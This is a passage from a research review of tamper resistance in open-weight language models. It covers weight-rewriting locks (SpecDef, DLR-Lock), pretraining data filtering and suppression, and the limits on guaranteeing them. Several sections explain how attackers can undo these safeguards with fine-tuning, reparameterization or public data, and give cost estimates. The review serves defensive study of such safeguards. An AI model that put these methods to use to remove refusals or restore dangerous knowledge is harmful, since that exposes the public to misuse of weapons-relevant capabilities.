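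If the multiplier is too small, the lock can help an attacker. When GPT-OSS-20B was trained at the lowest learning rate tested, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average run from 580 steps to 16, and the final score rose from 0.61 to 0.67, although at least one run diverged. Rosati and colleagues explain that the rewriting also enlarges the gradients, which speeds up training as long as it stays stable. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged.

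They also tried three training methods that correct for curvature. The most successful, Muon, learned faster with SpecDef at a multiplier of 1,000 than without SpecDef. At a multiplier of 100,000 it diverged in every run, so correcting for curvature was not enough to overcome SpecDef at that strength.

SpecDef works the same way whatever the training data contain. Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation that it "prevents training on all distributions", so a developer trying to fine-tune the model into a mathematics tutor would fail just as an attacker would. They hope later versions can make the curvature depend on the kind of data, as Zheng and colleagues did in simple models.

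### A limit on locks of this kind

Rosati and colleagues also prove that such locks offer little security. Under common assumptions about the data and the network, any rewriting that can raise the curvature without limit must act through the weight matrices. An adversary who knows enough can then restore normal training. This makes the model larger, but the added size grows only linearly.

The defender needs almost no extra resources to choose an enormous multiplier, but the resources the adversary needs to undo it grow roughly with its logarithm. In tests on a model with 360 million weights, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required about four times as many weights as the locked model had. Undoing a multiplier of 10 million required about ten times as many, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

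This much effort is enough to undo the lock, and an easier way may exist. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) argue that an informed attacker can detect and reverse simple rewritings that leave a model's answers unchanged, with negligible effort. Rosati and colleagues themselves say that SpecDef isn't secure.

They extend their conclusion to any method that works by making harmful training take longer. This goes beyond the theorem and relies on earlier studies suggesting that developers can't reliably trap a model in a bad minimum or move it far from every useful setting of the weights. They also doubt that flattening the loss alone would work, because a flatter loss allows larger steps. This challenges defences such as BECON, whose plateau gave little protection against long attacks.

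### Making training expensive instead

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple developed DLR-Lock, which hinders all fine-tuning without relying on extreme curvature. It replaces one part of every layer with a chain of about 140 to 150 thin layers, which together have about as many weights as the original part and learn to imitate it. A model that is only answering can discard each intermediate result after using it, but training has to store or recalculate those results to work out the gradients, and the chain produces many more of them.

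They fine-tuned a locked Qwen model with 600 million weights on Wikipedia articles, which directly measured how much locking hinders harmless training. To reach its best loss, the locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss, and at least 6.4 times as much computation once its extra calculation was included. It never matched the ordinary model's best loss, and at the highest learning rate its training diverged.

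The lock also has drawbacks for users who never train the model. It lowered the model's MMLU score from 40.3% to 36.8%. On a larger Qwen model, the strongest version of the lock made processing a prompt 1.2 to 2.4 times slower, depending on the prompt's length.

### Same answers, different ability to learn

SpecDef shows that a model's current behavior can be completely independent of how easily it learns. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model predicts a × b × x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is x. If a is 0 and b is 1, the model always answers 0, but one gradient step of size 1 raises a to 1 and makes every answer right. If both weights are 0, the model also always answers 0, but both gradients are zero, so it never learns. The paper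 extends the point to models whose developers had filtered dangerous text from the training data.

A model's knowledge and behavior therefore can't determine both properties in the identity claim. A SpecDef model gives each token almost the same probability as the original model does, so its safety is still only a few tokens deep. Yet a little ordinary fine-tuning no longer turns it into a useful harmful model. The common-cause argument must also assume that developers release models in a form that gradient descent can easily change, which is true of current models but not necessarily of every capable model.

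SpecDef is consistent with the claim that shallow safety and easy customizability are one property. The same rewriting makes safety hard to remove and the model hard to adapt, as the claim predicts.

### Accidents and attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the lock, from security, where someone is. SpecDef offers more safety than security. Someone who fine-tunes a locked model without thinking about its safeguards will see the training fail, instead of unknowingly getting a working model that has stopped refusing harmful requests. But protecting honest developers this way has a serious drawback, because they can't get the customized model they wanted. A lock mainly adds protection when users can't be relied on to use training methods that preserve refusals.

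Among deliberate attackers, a cost that grows linearly deters only those with little money or skill. Zloczower and colleagues cite research on attacks which observes that few realistic attackers could afford 100 fine-tuning steps but not 1,000. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI agents can increasingly supply the engineering expertise that tampering requires, so lack of skill may also deter fewer people over time. It adds that making tampering more expensive helps only until it costs as much as training a similar model from scratch, and it estimates that this training cost may be falling about fourfold each year.

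Also, not every attacker has to face the slow fine-tuning. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that one person can unlock a model and give it to everyone else. They estimate that unlocking a model this way takes about as many resources as applying DLR-Lock to it did.

### Who could use an untrainable model

Open weights have uses besides fine-tuning. Sakamoto and colleagues mention running a model on different hardware and inspecting or auditing it. A hospital could run a locked model on its own computers so that patients' records never leave the building. A customer could still adapt the model through its prompt, since prompting doesn't change the weights.

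But people with harmful aims can still use prompting too. SpecDef leaves a model's answers almost unchanged, so attacks that need no training and worked on the original model should still work.

SpecDef may also hinder people who only want to run a model. Many of them store the weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a small computer. Rosati and colleagues tried this compression as an attack, and it immediately made the rewritten model numerically unstable. When they rewrote every layer of the 360-million-weight model, the added layers also more than doubled its size.

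Slow fine-tuning most hurts people whose needs go beyond a prompt, such as a community that wants to teach a model its language, or researchers who study safety by retraining models. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-train only 70% of a model's weights and leave the rest at their random starting values. They propose giving only trusted users the list of which weights were trained. Trusted users can then avoid the untrained weights when they fine-tune, but anyone without the list will disturb those weights.

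On a task that requires judging whether a sentence answers a question, a model with about a billion weights scored 63.8% after full fine-tuning when pre-trained this way, and 79.4% when pre-trained normally. Wang and colleagues describe this as a "clear decoupling between pretrained capability and fine-tunability". However, both models had scored about 51% before fine-tuning, close to guessing, so this test provides little evidence about whether the method preserves ability. The key recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and anyone who receives it could pass it on.

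## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

The common-cause argument depends on the model already having harmful abilities from pre-training, so that a little fine-tuning can bring them out. If a developer removes the relevant text before pre-training, an attacker has to teach the model something new, which should take far more data and computation. A customer with an unrelated task should notice no difference.

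### A model that never read the papers

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They pre-trained language models with 6.9 billion weights, both with and without biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter first searches every document for 6,178 terms taken from papers on dangerous biology. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then scores the rest, and the developer discards those with high scores. This filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more terms, which removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of pre-training and 9% from a shorter final stage.

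The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers excluded 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered one 34.7%. Random guessing would score 25%. On a harder version of the test, in which a model rates each answer without being shown the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Strict filtering lowered the average score on general tests by less than one percentage point.

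The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 24,000 papers on dangerous biology, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best defences applied after pre-training. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), describes the same 10,000 steps as roughly what the filtered models needed to recover the lost performance.

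Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous text, because the model still had the dangerous knowledge. The same training left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged because they had never learned the material.

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with the five that undid Llama-2's safety training in 2023, but not in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run a few thousand more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing. The data may be the main obstacle, since it cost over $200,000 to make the WMDP questions and collections of papers, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

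If the data left out of training are public, people can obtain them and use them to fine-tune the model. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with protein language models, which predict missing parts of protein sequences instead of words. Models pre-trained without proteins from viruses were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good on others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. Recovery took at least 350 times as much computation in that model as in one with 35 million weights, so filtering might offer more protection in much larger models.

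### What filtering leaves in place

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a summary of the right paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with helpful documents in the prompt.

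Filtering also seems to do little to strengthen refusals. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, meaning precise facts found in relatively few documents, from propensities such as a willingness to comply, which a model can learn without reading harmful text. They tested a 1.7-billion-weight model that another team had pre-trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

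A model pre-trained without dangerous biology can therefore have refusals as shallow as any other model's. An attacker who removes them gets a model that complies but lacks the knowledge to answer. Because harmfulness rates mostly measure whether a model complies, filtering the training data could succeed without lowering them much.

### Suppressing a subject during pre-training

A model may still learn something about a subject from the text that remains after filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also use some of the removed text to train against the subject. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical documents from a collection of educational web pages, up to 20% of its tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical documents. Gradient ascent raises the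 loss, so this step made the model worse at predicting medical text. The ordinary steps in between continued to develop its other abilities.

They fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They measured a model's resistance as the number of fine-tuning tokens this took, using the learning rate that needed the fewest tokens for that model.

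The table compares filtering alone with filtering plus suppression. Losses are relative to the unfiltered model, so a positive number is worse. The biology column shows the loss on correct answers to biology questions, the harmless subject closest to medicine.

| Weights | PubMed tokens needed, filtering → with suppression | Ratio | General loss, filtering → with suppression | Biology loss, filtering → with suppression |
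|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 → 0.39 million | 3.05 | −0.03 → +0.02 | +0.49 → +1.01 |
| 224 million | 0.12 → 0.47 million | 4.07 | −0.02 → +0.03 | +0.30 → +0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.12 → 1.58 million | 13.53 | −0.02 → +0.04 | +0.40 → +0.70 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 → 2.09 million | 20.36 | −0.02 → +0.01 | +0.44 → +0.59 |

Suppression helped more in larger models, even though the largest model had a weaker form of it than the others. It slightly increased general loss. RMU, an unlearning method applied after pre-training, raised the number of tokens by less than half at every size.

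Glarou and Jaggi also varied the strength of suppression in the three smaller model sizes. Increasing it at first added a lot of resistance with little general loss, but further increases mostly added loss. The larger the model, the more resistance it gained for the same general loss. This trend would undermine the trade-off claim if it continued, but it covers only small models, each pre-trained once.

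Performance drops more in subjects close to medicine. A loss increase of 0.59 on biology answers means that the largest suppressed model typically gave each correct token about 45% less probability than the unfiltered model did. Filtering alone lowered it by about 36%.

The amounts of fine-tuning are also tiny. The 2.09 million tokens that undid the strongest suppression are about 50 training steps, or 0.010% of the model's pre-training tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering alone resisted over a hundred times as many tokens, but the two figures measure different things. A model could match the unfiltered model on PubMed text without matching its medical knowledge. When the filtered 521-million-weight model matched it on PubMed text, its loss on medical exam answers was still 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, slightly worse than before fine-tuning. It may mostly have learned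 how medical papers are written. The suppressed model's exam loss was still 2.32 above the unfiltered model's at the same point, so its medical knowledge had not fully returned either.

### The same model, rewritten

All these comparisons fine-tune a model's weights as its developer saved them, but SpecDef showed that the same model can be written in many other ways. The two-weight example used to explain it predicts u × v and has a loss of ½(uv − 2)², so the weights (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both predict 1. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the first prediction to about 1.02 and the second to about 1.16, a change about eight times as large.

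In their paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* in a similar way. The rewriting needs no data or training and leaves each model's answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned all the versions directly on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates and kept 100 other questions for testing:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
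|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rewriting the filtered model's weights closed its whole gap with the unfiltered model. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it slower to learn than the released filtered model, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues go as far as to call the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* an artefact of how the weights were written.

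That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, rewriting closed only about three-fifths of the gap. With 100 test questions and three runs per version, chance could explain the remaining six-point gap, but it could also explain part of the improvement. Rosati and colleagues also did not try to make the unfiltered model learn faster. If rewriting can speed up both models, the gap might return when each is compared at its fastest.

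The attack also differed greatly from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It lasted 293 updates instead of 10,000, used plain gradient descent at one learning rate, and trained on quiz questions instead of papers. In the two-weight model, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.08 speeds up (1, 1) about as much as rewriting does, so a better learning rate might have made rewriting unnecessary. The questions included the easily guessed ones, so a model could improve by learning which kinds of answer tend to be right, without learning any biology. The experiment does show that a difference in learning speed over a short attack doesn't prove that knowledge is missing, but filtering may still help against a long one. Rosati and colleagues limit the finding to these runs and this training budget. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

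### Why missing information is no guarantee

The mathematical part of the paper is better supported. It concerns whether a developer could measure how much harmful information a model contains and then guarantee that relearning it will take at least a certain number of steps. The measure is mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one quantity from another. The mutual information between a model's weights and a fair coin toss is one bit if you can determine the result from the weights, and zero if the weights are independent of the toss.

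Rewriting a model with a reversible rule leaves its mutual information unchanged, because anyone who knows the rule can convert either version into the other. A guarantee based only on mutual information must therefore be the same for every version, so it can't exceed the number of steps the fastest version needs to relearn a task. In one run with a very small language model that Rosati and colleagues had trained to forget two categories of news, one version relearned a task in 25 steps and another in 280, so the guarantee could be at most 25 steps.

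In the worst case, the guarantee is worthless. With a at 0 and b at 1, the paper's a × b × x model gives answers that contain no information about the right ones, yet it needs only one step to learn the task. A guarantee that starts from zero information can therefore promise only one step. (The program length that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use would give the right verdict here, since one training step is a very short program.)

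Filtering fits this argument because it makes the weights independent of the documents the developer removed. The weights can still depend on the subject, because the model may have learned most of what a dangerous task requires from chemistry textbooks and harmless biology papers, just as b was already 1 in the example.

The order of training examples can also change how fast a model relearns something without changing how much information about it the weights hold. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway to a target. One harmful example has a target of either 1 or −1, and all the harmless examples have a target of 0. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If three harmless examples follow it, the weight ends at 0.0625 or −0.0625. In both cases the weight's sign shows which target the harmful example had, so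 the weight holds one bit of information about it. But when fine-tuning repeats the harmful example, the weight gets within 0.15 of the target in two steps if the harmful example came last in training, and in three steps if the harmless examples followed it.

Rosati and colleagues say that this limits what can be guaranteed, but that filtering and unlearning can still be useful. A guarantee would also require a bound on how fast any realistic attack can change the model, and nobody has found one for a large language model.

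### What rewriting means for curvature

Rewriting the weights also affects any argument that relies on curvature. In the two-weight model, the curvature of the loss in the v direction is u², so it rises from 1 to 16 when the weights change from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25). The curvature in the u direction falls from 1 to about 0.06. The two versions behave identically, even though the curvature is the same in both directions for the first and 256 times as large in the v direction for the second.

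The claim that safety is sharply curved in a few directions is therefore about one set of weights, not about how a model behaves. Rescaled weights could in principle explain part of the hundredfold fall in curvature that Guo and colleagues measured. Comparing refusals with science answers in the same model is more reliable because both measurements use the same weights, but rescaling could still sharpen directions that matter more for one than for the other.

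Curvature still helps predict what gradient descent will do, because the rewriting that changes the curvature also changes the path of training. The predicted damage from a change to the model also stays the same if the change is rewritten along with the model. Raising v by 0.1 in the first version corresponds to raising it by 0.025 in the second. The predicted damage, ½hd² for curvature h and distance d, is 0.005 both times. The overlap score that Springer and colleagues calculated also stays the same when a given change is rewritten this way. But fine-tuning the rewritten model would produce a different change, and possibly a different score.

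Some measurements of internal activity have a similar problem. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) applied five rewritings to language models and found that they changed how many components one method counted in the models' activity. But the rewriting that Rosati and colleagues used on their small language model left its internal activity unchanged, so a probe trained on that activity would give the same results before and after.

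### What a developer gives up

Filtering a subject out of the training data makes it unavailable to every user of the model. A university that wants a virology tutor has to restore the missing knowledge with much the same training an attacker would use. The identity claim therefore holds within that subject, where resistance to tampering and loss of customizability are the same thing.

Filtering also removes more of a subject than the dangerous part. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents picked out by the keyword search in *Deep Ignorance* were about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Suppression can leave a legitimate user with a worse model even after the subject has been restored. When the suppressed 521-million-weight model in *DETER* had caught up on PubMed text, its loss on general exam answers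 was 0.71 above that of the unfiltered model, compared with 0.15 for filtering alone.

The identity claim also predicts that a filtered model should be harder to teach unrelated subjects. The little evidence available suggests otherwise. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned an unfiltered model and a filtered one on the same 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained two or more of the listed terms:

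| Test | Unfiltered, before → after | Filtered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.7% → 43.6% | 44.7% → 41.6% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.6% → 75.7% | 76.7% → 76.2% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 51.9% → 61.6% | 54.1% → 61.7% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.2% → 55.7% | 55.8% → 55.7% |
| Dangerous biology (harder to guess) | 43.6% → 45.6% | 33.9% → 35.8% |

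The two models responded to the training in much the same way, and they finished with almost equal scores on LAMBADA, the only test where scores rose a lot. The training is a weak test of trainability because it was designed to check whether the filtered model was merely unused to multiple-choice questions. Most scores barely changed or fell, and the researchers did not report how many steps each model needed.

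The protein models provide a second hint. Maiwald and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of a protein touch. The classifier was 0.6 percentage points more accurate for non-viral proteins with the largest filtered model than with the unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi did not test how well their suppressed models learn subjects other than medicine, so suppression may impair a wider range of abilities than filtering.

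Harmless training on a closely related subject can also restore some of what filtering removed. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, it also improved on viral ones, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model improved too, so the filtered model still lagged behind. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the filtered knowledge, but a customer who trained the same model on ordinary biology might restore some of it.

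Legitimate users can work around the missing knowledge by putting the relevant papers in the prompt, but attackers can do the same. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Maiwald et al., 2026) describes a training method that confines sensitive, dual-use knowledge to a small set of weights. The developer can remove those weights before releasing the model and keep a complete version for trusted users.
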